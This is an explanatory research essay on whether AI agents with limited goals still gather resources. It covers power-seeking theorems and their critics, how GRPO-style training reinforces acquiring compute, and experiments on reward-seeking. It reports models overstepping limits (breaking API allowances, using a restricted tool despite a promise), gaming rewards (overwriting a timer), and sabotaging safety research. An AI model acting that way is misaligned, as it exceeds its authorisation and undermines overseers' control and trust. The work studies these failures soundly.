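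The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks by the designer's true standard. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, a driving task and a pinball game. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The guarantee applies when the score may overrate the agent's work but can't underrate it by more than a fixed amount. The experiments also had other sources of error, because the quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the distribution they were meant to draw from.

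### Aiming for a set amount

A satisficer accepts anything above its aspiration level, including the maximum. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe agents that aim for a set amount and treat more as a miss. In the simplest case, the agent has to make its expected score equal a target. With a target of 70, it can mix plans A and B by choosing B one time in three:

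$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 69 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 72 = 70.$$

On a longer task, the agent updates its target as it goes. It works out the range of expected totals it can still reach after each possible action, then picks a target for each action so that these targets average out to the current one. After seeing the result of its action, it sets a new target for the rest of the task. For example, an agent aiming for 70 points might take a step that earns 30 or 50 with equal probability. It could then aim for 30 more in either case and finish with 60 or 80. It could also aim for 40 more after the bad result and 20 more after the good one, and finish with 70 either way. Dima and colleagues prove that their method meets any reachable target if the agent's model of the world is correct and the agent can never return to an earlier situation.

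The target can cover several quantities at once. In one example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. A designer could also ask for an expected score between 70 and 75 and at most 8 hours of computing.

But because the targets are averages, they allow occasional extremes. If the agent chooses A 74% of the time, B 25% and E 1%, its expected score is about 70 and it uses about 6.5 hours on average, even though one run in 100 takes 400 hours. An allowance that must hold on every run rules out plan E. Armstrong's worry also applies in a weaker form. Always becoming a maximizer would overshoot a target of 70, but the agent could meet the target on average by doing so one time in 26 and choosing A otherwise. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent with a set target usually has many ways to reach it, which lets them add safety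 criteria that favour more conservative actions. Those criteria have to exclude such lotteries, because the target does not.

Their method plans with a model of the world supplied in advance, whereas language-model agents learn their policies through training. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) tried to train agents to aim for a set expected reward. Preliminary results were promising when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs, but their training method fell short in more complex settings.

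## Whether agents with limited goals still gather resources

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 70 could accept a plan that takes over another team's computers, as long as the plan scores at least 70. Alex Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a version of this claim, with a precise definition of "tend", in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. By power they mean roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes, so a second server gives an agent power if it makes new outcomes possible.

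### Redirecting an agent by changing its goal

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The agent can go left, where a ghost kills it at once, or right, where it can get either a cherry or an apple. The agent's goal, not the game's usual score, determines the value of each of these three outcomes. An agent that values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 goes left. If the value of death is swapped with that of either fruit, the agent goes right. So every goal that leads the agent to choose death has two rearranged versions that lead it to stay alive.

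An agent's decision-making is retargetable if rearranging its goal like this can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. The orbit of a goal is the set of all its rearranged versions. A goal with three different values has six versions, and death has the highest value in only two of them.

Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that aren't maximizers, including satisficers, agents that try to get the lowest value, and agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability. The results don't cover an agent that always goes left, whatever its goal, because that agent isn't retargetable.

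A lack of skill can also keep an agent from being retargetable. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about collecting treasure in a temple, an older learning method called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so making the treasure in other rooms more valuable can't send it there. A method called Go-Explore explores much better, so changing the reward can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods will become more retargetable as they improve, which would make power-seeking tendencies more common.

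### A satisficer with four possible outcomes

Suppose an agent has written a program. It can deliver the program now, which leads to outcome W, or take a second server and then choose among outcomes X, Y and Z. Its goal assigns the values 9, 6, 3 and 0 to the four outcomes in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and W has each value in six of them.

Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer is equally likely to pick any outcome that meets its threshold. If the threshold is 8, only the outcome worth 9 is acceptable. The agent delivers now in the 6 versions where that outcome is W and takes the server in the other 18.

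If the threshold is 5, two outcomes are acceptable. In 12 of the 24 versions, one of them is W, and the agent is equally likely to deliver now or take the server. In the other 12, both acceptable outcomes require the server, so the agent always takes it. If the threshold is 2, at least two of the three acceptable outcomes require the server, so the agent is more likely than not to take it in every version.

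Lowering the threshold doesn't make this satisficer less likely, on average, to take the server. Averaged over the 24 versions, it takes the server 75% of the time at every threshold that at least one outcome meets, because three of the four outcomes require the server.

Whether an agent with a limited goal still gathers resources depends on how it chooses among acceptable outcomes. It could choose at random between taking the server and delivering now whenever both can lead to an acceptable outcome, or it could deliver now whenever W is good enough. The table gives the chance that the agent takes the server under each rule, averaged over the 24 versions.

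| Threshold | Acceptable outcomes | Picks an acceptable outcome at random | Picks an acceptable action at random | Delivers now if W is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 0 | 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

An agent that delivers now whenever it can becomes more restrained as its threshold falls, as a designer would hope of a satisficer. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the agent favours W for reasons other than W's value. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover Simon's satisficer, which takes the first option that is good enough, if it always considers delivering now first.

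### What the theorem says

Let $S$ be the smaller set of outcomes, $L$ the larger one, and $p(L \mid u)$ the probability that an agent with goal $u$ chooses an outcome in $L$. The theorem says that in every orbit

$$\#\{u' : p(L \mid u') > p(S \mid u')\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{u' : p(L \mid u') < p(S \mid u')\}$$

where # counts versions of the goal and $n$ is the number of copies of $S$ that $L$ contains. The proof works by counting. Each version that favours $S$ has $n$ rearrangements that favour $L$, and none of these rearrangements counts twice.

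In the server example, $n$ is 3. At a threshold of 8, 18 versions favour the server and 6 favour delivering now, which only just satisfies the inequality. At a threshold of 5, 12 versions favour the server, none favours delivering now, and 12 are ties. Ties also make up four of the six versions in Turner and Tadepalli's own example of a satisficer playing Pac-Man, with values of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3. Only the other two versions favour staying alive.

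The theorem doesn't measure how strongly an agent wants power. An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the four outcomes at random also takes the server 75% of the time, so it satisfies the inequality. It ends up with more resources, but it would be odd to say it was seeking them.

The theorem also does not predict what any one trained system will do. A system has one goal, not 24, and if that goal values W at 9 and the threshold is 8, the system delivers now.

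Having more options isn't always enough, either, because the larger set has to contain copies of the smaller one. Suppose the second server is unreliable. Delivering now leads to W for certain, but the server offers only two gambles, one with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Y, and one with these chances reversed. Let the values be 10, 9 and 0, and the threshold 8. If W is worth 10 or 9, neither gamble is worth more than 7, so the agent delivers now. It takes the server only in the two versions out of six where W is worth 0, even though the server offers more options.

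### Before and after the agent succeeds

An agent that has met a pass mark gains nothing from more resources. This is compatible with the theorem, which also covers agents with pass-fail goals, because the theorem is about which outcomes an agent can reach, not whether it has already reached a good enough one.

If only one of the four outcomes passes, the goal has four possible versions, one for each outcome. In three of them the agent can't pass without the second server, just as it can't when a bug is too hard to fix within the allowance.

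Now suppose the agent already has a program that passes, and nothing it does next can change that. All four outcomes are worth 1, so the goal has only one version and the server adds no value. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer still takes the server 75% of the time, because it chooses at random among the four acceptable outcomes. An agent may therefore acquire resources even when the task gives it no incentive to, if nothing in its decision rule favours leaving them alone.

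If taking the server reduces the value even slightly, from 1 to 0.99, a maximizer never takes it, but a satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 still takes it 75% of the time.

### Can a count of goals predict behaviour?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't support fears of a catastrophe. He separates the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. And an agent that does pursue power might not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

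This objection has less force against the worry that an agent will take computing resources without authorization, because even a weak preference for a second server could lead it to take one. Some of Thorstad's other objections apply equally to small and large acquisitions.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would favour robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Designers also don't pick rewards at random from the set of possible rearrangements. Thorstad thinks we should ask what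 agents will do given the choices designers are likely to make.

He also imagines giving agents access to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that they can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If they wouldn't, because an intelligent agent would see that its states are all much alike, then we can't learn much from counting states about whether agents will avoid being shut down.

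The server example has the same weakness. Suppose the agent can deliver its program under any of nine file names, and its goal can give each name a different value. Nine outcomes now don't require the server, and three do. The random satisficer takes the server 25% of the time on average, down from 75%, though the server is just as useful as before. The count depends on what we treat as separate outcomes, and the theorem includes no rule for deciding that.

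In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how an agent would choose if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open. But Gallow doesn't think power-seeking in general follows from random desires. Acquiring a resource doesn't always keep options open, since an agent that takes a server without permission might lose access to everything else.

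Turner himself later questioned how these results apply to trained agents. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli say they use the term "reward function" loosely. Turner had argued earlier in 2022 that a reward changes a network during training but doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get reward. If he is right, a theorem about rearranged rewards applies to trained agents only when different rewards produce correspondingly different goals. Turner and Tadepalli expect they would, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, but they call this speculation.

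Turner has since written that the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses internally to make plans, not about the best policy for a reward function. He thinks his 2021 paper on optimal policies badly confused the two, and his 2022 paper did so less. By March 2024 he also doubted other arguments for catastrophic risk, as he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

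Defenders of these arguments have conceded some of this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses random goals to represent ignorance, because if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. The paper concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents will tend to seek power, but that we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The unreliable server shows how this can happen. A maximizer takes it in two of the six versions if the values are 10, 9 and 0, but in four of the six if they are 10, 5 and 0.

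The paper finds that such predictions are more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That much power would be useful for almost any goal, because an agent could use it to bring about almost any outcome. Whether a smaller gain, such as a second server, is worth taking depends far more on the agent's goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. In reply to Gallow, it says this argument doesn't rely on random goals because it starts from assumptions about the agent's persistence. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

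When a task's score is known, the marginal value of a resource often shows both whether an agent has an incentive to acquire it and how strong that incentive is. Counting the possible goals that favor gathering resources is a poor substitute in that case. Counting may be more useful when nobody knows what goal an agent has learned, though even then training probably makes some goals much more likely than others.

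### Which limited goals avoid the problem

A low threshold isn't enough to escape the theorem, as the server example shows, and neither is capping the value of outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that if there are finitely many outcomes, their values always have an upper limit, and one can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the agent's choices.

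Thorstad suggests bounded utilities as one way to stop an agent from draining resources from one place to use them elsewhere. A bound could make this less attractive by limiting how much the agent can gain, but the theorem would still apply to all the rearranged versions of the bounded goal.

Turner and Tadepalli's most general result covers any agent that chooses only by the expected values of its options, including one that aims for an exact expected score and doesn't care how it gets there. Dima and colleagues' extra safety criteria could take their agents outside this result, since those criteria can favour some ways of reaching the target over others. Taylor's quantilizer can also fall outside it, because the proof for quantilizers assumes that the starting distribution gives every option the same probability, which a distribution based on human behaviour normally wouldn't.

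Limiting a goal in time removes one reason to acquire resources. If an agent cares only about what it delivers by Friday, its goal gives it no reason to secure servers for the following week. A short enough limit can also put the larger set of outcomes out of reach. Turner and Tadepalli count everything a player of Montezuma's Revenge can reach in 1,000 steps, but a player with only a few steps couldn't leave the first room. However, a deadline can make a second server more valuable before Friday if the agent would otherwise finish late.

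A goal can also be narrow in scope. An agent that cares only about the contents of one file has little use for most of what more servers would let it do. If it can already produce the file it needs, another server doesn't help, but it might still take one if it chooses at random among acceptable outcomes. The designer can prevent this by giving the agent a rule to leave everything else alone whenever possible.

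Limiting the means an agent may use is the most direct way to deal with unauthorized acquisition. Suppose the second server is outside the agent's allowance and, under the agent's goal, any result that depends on unauthorized resources is unacceptable. At a threshold of 5, the agent never takes the server. It delivers now in the 12 versions where W is worth 9 or 6, and has to report failure in the other 12, where no outcome is acceptable.

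The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the goals under consideration to include the rearranged ones, and the designer has ruled out every goal that would make the forbidden outcomes acceptable. Thorstad includes such constraints among his possible fixes. But training has to give the agent this goal, and a reward based only on the finished program gives the agent no reason to care which server it used.

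## What reinforcement learning reinforces under each kind of score

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to leave a second server alone only through the rewards its attempts earn. The usual training methods rescale those rewards before using them, so a large gain in reward can end up influencing the model no more than a tiny one. The marginal value of a resource is therefore only a rough guide to what a model learns about it.

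### How GRPO compares attempts

One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict rewards, and compares each attempt's reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and compares the rewards of attempts at the same task with each other.

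The model first attempts the task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The trainer then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the changes small. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question and raised its model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

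Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not that token helped. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately. With such a grader, a designer could give a low score to the step in which an agent took a processor, even if the attempt passed.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if every attempt includes the same action, some attempts make that action more likely and others make it less likely, with little overall effect. To learn that extra compute raises the score, the model needs groups in which some attempts take it and others don't. If the model takes extra compute once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in every 125 groups of eight attempts will contain an example.

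### Groups of eight

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and one of them uses a spare processor. If all eight pass, every attempt earns the mean reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. Training on these attempts therefore neither reinforces nor discourages using the spare processor.

Now suppose the task is to speed up a program, with a graded score. Seven attempts score 0.80 and the one with the spare processor scores 0.82. The mean is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066, so the best attempt gets

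$$\frac{0.82 - 0.8025}{0.0066} \approx 2.65$$

and the others get −0.38 each. If the best attempt had scored 0.90, its advantage would still be 2.65, because a larger gap increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. The exact value is the square root of 7.

Some trainers add a small constant to the standard deviation to keep the calculation stable, as *AgentMath* (2025) does. With a constant of 0.0001, the attempt that scored 0.82 would get 2.61. An attempt that led the others by only 0.0001 would get 0.66, so the size of the gap does matter when the gap is tiny.

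In the third case, the bug is so hard that only the attempt with the spare processor passes. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, and the successful attempt again gets 2.65. Training on this pass-fail task reinforces using the spare processor as strongly as training on the graded task did.

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
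| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A pass-fail task therefore teaches less and less about acquiring resources as the model masters it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group "silent" if all its attempts pass or all fail. When each attempt passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability

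$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

A group gives no training signal when its attempts all pass or all fail. With eight attempts per group, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups at a pass rate of 50%, and in about 92% at a pass rate of 99%. This is less common in larger groups. With 64 attempts and a 99% pass rate, only about 53% of groups give no signal.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using a small Llama model's success rate on each. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of groups would provide no learning signal because every attempt would get the same score. That figure includes groups for problems the model was failing as well as those it had mastered. If an agent takes a spare processor and every attempt in its group fails, GRPO doesn't discourage it from taking one next time.

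If an agent learned to start extra processors while the bugs were hard, its rewards also give it no pressure to stop once it has mastered them. A very small penalty could change that. If all eight attempts pass and the one that used a spare processor loses 0.01 for it, that attempt's advantage falls from 0 to −2.65.

Graded tasks rarely stop giving a training signal, because eight measured running times are almost never identical. If extra compute makes no real difference, the attempts that use it will score better than the others in some groups and worse in others, and the effects should roughly cancel over time. But if extra compute gives even a slight real improvement, the model can keep learning to use it long after the program is fast enough for anyone's purposes.

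### Changing the size of the update

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is controversial. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, so an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean.

The delivery-route program's average quality rises by 10 points with each doubling of compute. Suppose seven attempts use the same amount of compute and the eighth uses twice as much. The table gives the eighth attempt's advantage, averaged over many such groups, with the graded reward and with the pass mark of 70.

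| Units of compute (seven attempts / eighth) | Graded, with division | Pass mark, with division | Graded, no division | Pass mark, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 / 4 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 4 / 8 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 8 / 16 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Without the division, the advantage is proportional to the extra reward from the compute, so the pass-fail task reinforces acquiring compute more strongly near the pass mark. With the division, the graded task reinforces it more strongly in every row. Doubling the compute adds only 0.10 to the graded reward, but it puts the eighth attempt ahead of most of the others nearly every time, and after rescaling the advantage depends on that consistency. Dividing every graded reward by ten would not weaken the reinforcement, because GRPO would give exactly the same advantages.

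Bay and Yearick prove that, for pass-fail tasks, GRPO's update points from what the failed attempts have in common toward what the successful ones have in common, and that its size is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of its update is proportional to the standard deviation squared. All else equal, a group with one pass in eight gives an update about 66% as large as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO therefore learns relatively less from rare successes, including those that depended on extra compute.

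In simulated training on 6,000 problems, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Unlike in a real language model, learning on one problem could not affect another, because each problem had its own policy consisting of a single number.

Dr. GRPO's second change, which affects how many tokens an agent uses, is to stop averaging over the tokens in each attempt. In the original formula, this averaging weakens the penalty per token for long failures. GRPO pushes down each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens only a tenth as hard as each token in a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage. Among passing attempts, the shorter one gets the stronger push per token.

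Another method, DAPO, discards silent groups and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones. If 44% of groups are silent, a batch of 100 normally contains 56 useful groups, while DAPO fills it with 100. The model learns the same thing from any particular group, but each batch includes more groups from tasks whose outcome is still in doubt. Extra compute is most likely to decide whether an attempt passes on those tasks, so DAPO could speed up the learning of acquisition along with everything else.

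*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives even more weight to rare successes. Its method for pass-fail tasks, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, so a lone pass in a group of eight has an advantage of 7. It does this because it tries to raise the logarithm of the pass rate, which makes going from 1% to 2% worth as much as going from 50% to 100%. In the paper's experiments, models trained with MaxRL needed up to 20 times less sampling when solving problems than models trained with GRPO. If a spare processor turns a nearly hopeless bug into an occasional success, MaxRL reinforces using it more strongly than GRPO or Dr. GRPO would.

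### Rewarding the best of many attempts

Someone looking for a new algorithm or a record-breaking program doesn't care about the average attempt, because one outstanding result is enough. For this kind of work, researchers have developed training objectives that reward the best of several attempts. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this for programming tasks, where the score can be either pass-fail or the number of tests passed. The pass-fail objective is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. The graded one is the expected value of the highest score among them:

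$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(R_1, \dots, R_k)\right].$$

On a pass-fail task, the incentive to improve on easy problems shrinks even faster under this objective than under ordinary training. If each attempt passes 90% of the time, at least one of ten is practically certain to pass, so further improvement gains almost nothing. If each attempt passes 1% of the time, raising that to 2% nearly doubles the chance that at least one of the ten passes, from 9.6% to 18.3%.

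With a graded score, rewarding the best of several attempts can encourage gambles. Suppose an agent that gets straight to work always scores 0.80. An agent that first tries to get a second processor succeeds one time in ten and scores 1.00; otherwise it scores 0.60, because it has lost time. Its average is 0.64, so ordinary training would discourage the attempt. But the best of ten such tries scores 0.86 on average, so training on the best of ten would favour trying to get the processor, even though doing so lowers the score on most attempts.

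*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that on pass-fail tasks, rewarding the best of $k$ attempts has the same effect as making the penalty for moving away from the starting model depend on the task's difficulty. On graded tasks, the penalty also depends on the reward of each individual answer. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning from the best of $k$ attempts is in general $k$ times as demanding as ordinary reinforcement learning.

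*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it. Its objective lies between rewarding the average attempt and rewarding only the best. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, it sets this balance by giving more weight to attempts with higher rewards and fixing the overall inequality of the weights in advance. In the group with seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.82, the best attempt gets about 63% of the weight. As with GRPO, it would have gotten the same share with a score of 0.90, and the model learns nothing from a group with eight equal scores.

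The method also starts new attempts from the best earlier ones, since a fast program is a more promising starting point than a slow one. If extra compute helped produce the fast program, later attempts benefit from it even without having that compute. The method is meant for problems with no known best answer, so the scores may never all reach the same maximum, at which point learning would stop.

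### Does a trained model want reward?

So far this describes which actions become more frequent. We can't tell from this what the model is trying to achieve, which affects what it will do on a task with a different score.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward. His example is an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever the agent puts trash in a can. Pressing the button strengthens whatever the agent was computing at the time, such as how to recognise trash and pick it up. The agent may later find out that the button causes these changes, but it has learned to care about trash, so knowing this gives it no reason to press the button itself.

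Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself. He is answering the common reply that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but that isn't what most people care about most. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He allows that an agent could become one if it was already thinking about reward when it chose the actions that training strengthened.

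An agent that used spare processors to fix hard bugs during training might come out wanting to fix bugs, wanting high scores, or habitually starting every processor it can find. All three would have earned the same reward. On an easy bug, an agent that wants a high score has nothing to gain from another processor once it has passed, but an agent with the habit may start the processors anyway. Bounding the task therefore does more to limit resource gathering in an agent that wants reward than in one that has only picked up the habit. But an agent that wants reward is also more likely to ignore its compute allowance when it thinks the grader won't notice.

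In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), Turner replies to the many people who took the growth of reward hacking as evidence against his view. He says the term covers both gaming the specification, such as writing the expected answers into a program to pass the tests, and optimizing reward, which means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks almost all the known cases are specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a version of Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

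That experiment tested only tampering with the reward. As Turner points out, an agent can also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and nobody knows how to test for this reliably, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. He has also withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that agents wouldn't know about reward early in training, when their goals were forming. Language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that they won't emerge spontaneously from ordinary training.

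One commenter asked how much of this was due to coding rewards being closer to pass-fail, and suggested that AI systems might learn to maximize real-valued rewards. The GRPO arithmetic gives this idea some support, because a graded score can keep reinforcing small improvements after a pass-fail score has stopped. But a hard pass-fail task can reinforce extra effort just as strongly, and learning to make a program as fast as possible isn't the same as learning to want reward. The same commenter mentioned an AI that was meant to minimize a program's running time but overwrote the timer to show zero. Another commenter replied that even this could be specification gaming, since the timer supplies information to the reward function and arguably isn't part of it.

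Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, except where an AI can overwrite the reward itself. His doubt is reasonable for unauthorized acquisition, because an agent that wants the fastest possible program has as much reason to take someone else's processor as an agent that wants the highest possible reward does.

### Evidence that training can produce reward-seeking

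Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a test of whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One set described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. For example, if the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in favour of the grader is 50 percentage points.

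They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everyone.

Another of their tests resembles unauthorized acquisition. The model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. Beliefs about the grader made little difference to whether the early version of o3 kept its promise, but a large difference to whether the late version did. A model like the late version might stay within its resource allowance when it thinks the grader rewards honesty, and exceed it when it thinks only the result counts.

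The measure appears to work as intended. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to hack its rewards. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap rose much less for a second model that seemed to have learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Turner's essay, that training would give a model no particular concern for what earns reward. But they don't show that o3 is a reward optimizer in his sense, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also tested versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training, and they didn't compare training on pass-fail rewards with training on graded ones.

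Reinforcement learning can also change a model's behaviour well beyond what was rewarded. *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, an article in The Decoder, describes an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned reward hacking also sabotaged safety research. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in ordinary conversation but not in programming.

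### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same model on the same task twice, once with each kind of score, and compares how often the resulting agents acquire resources. The delivery-route task would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the quality of its routes and others on different pass marks. Every copy would have the same allowance and access to an unlocked second server that it was not permitted to use.

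If the arithmetic is a good guide, the copy with an easy pass mark should learn little about the second server, and the copy with the graded score should learn to use it more and more. A copy whose pass mark is just beyond what its allowance can reach should at first learn to use the server nearly as fast as the graded copy. Researchers would have to run the experiment both with and without dividing by the standard deviation, because the table above suggests that this choice alone could reverse which score reinforces acquisition more strongly. They could then give all the copies the same easy pass-fail task. If a copy still took the second server, it would be showing a habit learned in the earlier training, since the new score doesn't reward taking it.

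## Experiments with graded rewards and resource limits

One published experiment comes close to comparing graded and pass-fail rewards. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Xinjie Shen trained a small language model on tasks with a graded reward and a stated resource limit, then counted how often it broke the limit. Every model in the experiment was trained on a graded reward, so the results can't be compared with those from pass-fail training. They do show what a model can learn from a graded reward when its instructions state the limit.

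### A limit that the agent can break

In the main task, the agent has a deadline and a list of jobs, each with a set value. It can run a job on its own computer or send it to an outside service through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The instructions state how many requests the agent may send in total. The reward rises with the value of the finished jobs.

Nothing stops the agent from going over its allowance. The environment only keeps a record. If the agent has already sent $u$ requests and sends $q$ more, it breaks the rule when

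$$u + q > A,$$

where $A$ is the allowance. Switching to another account doesn't help, because those requests count towards the same total. Neither does a billing credit, which makes the invoice smaller but leaves the record of requests as it was.

In two attempts at the same jobs, a larger allowance raised the agent's score. With a small allowance, the agent sent four jobs to the service, used 9 requests and did a later job itself, scoring 0.708 out of a possible 1. With a larger allowance, it sent eight jobs, used 17 requests and scored 1. It followed the rules both times.

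Shen accepted a task only if it passed two checks. First, some plan within the rules had to reach a minimum goal, so that an agent never had to cheat to do an acceptable job. Second, some plan that broke the rules had to earn more than every plan that kept them. A violation counts as profitable only if it earns more than the best permitted plan. Where Shen couldn't calculate that plan's reward, the comparison is with an upper bound on what any permitted plan could earn. For example, if an agent exceeds its request limit by one and wastes the extra request, the violation doesn't count as profitable.

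These tasks are open-ended with the small allowance, because the agent could earn more with extra requests, but bounded with the larger one.

### What training changed

Shen started with Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Shen used GRPO to train one copy on the task reward alone. A second copy got the same reward, minus 1 point for any attempt that broke a rule. The test used 24 sets of jobs, with two attempts at each, so every figure below comes from 48 attempts.

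| | Starting model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts over the small allowance | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done, small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward raised the number of attempts that broke the limit from 13 to 36. Breaking the limit increased the model's reward in only 6 of the 13 attempts before training, but in 34 of the 36 after it. The starting model may often have exceeded the limit through carelessness, but careless violations wouldn't increase the reward as consistently as the trained model's did.

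The behaviour also appeared on tasks where the starting model hadn't shown it. In a related test, the starting model stayed within the limit in all four attempts at nine of the twelve sets of jobs. After training on the task reward, the model broke the limit in 32 of 36 attempts at those nine sets, and gained from doing so every time.

The problem is easy to miss because all of the extra work was real. A developer who tested the trained model only with the larger allowance would have seen it do more work than before without breaking any rule.

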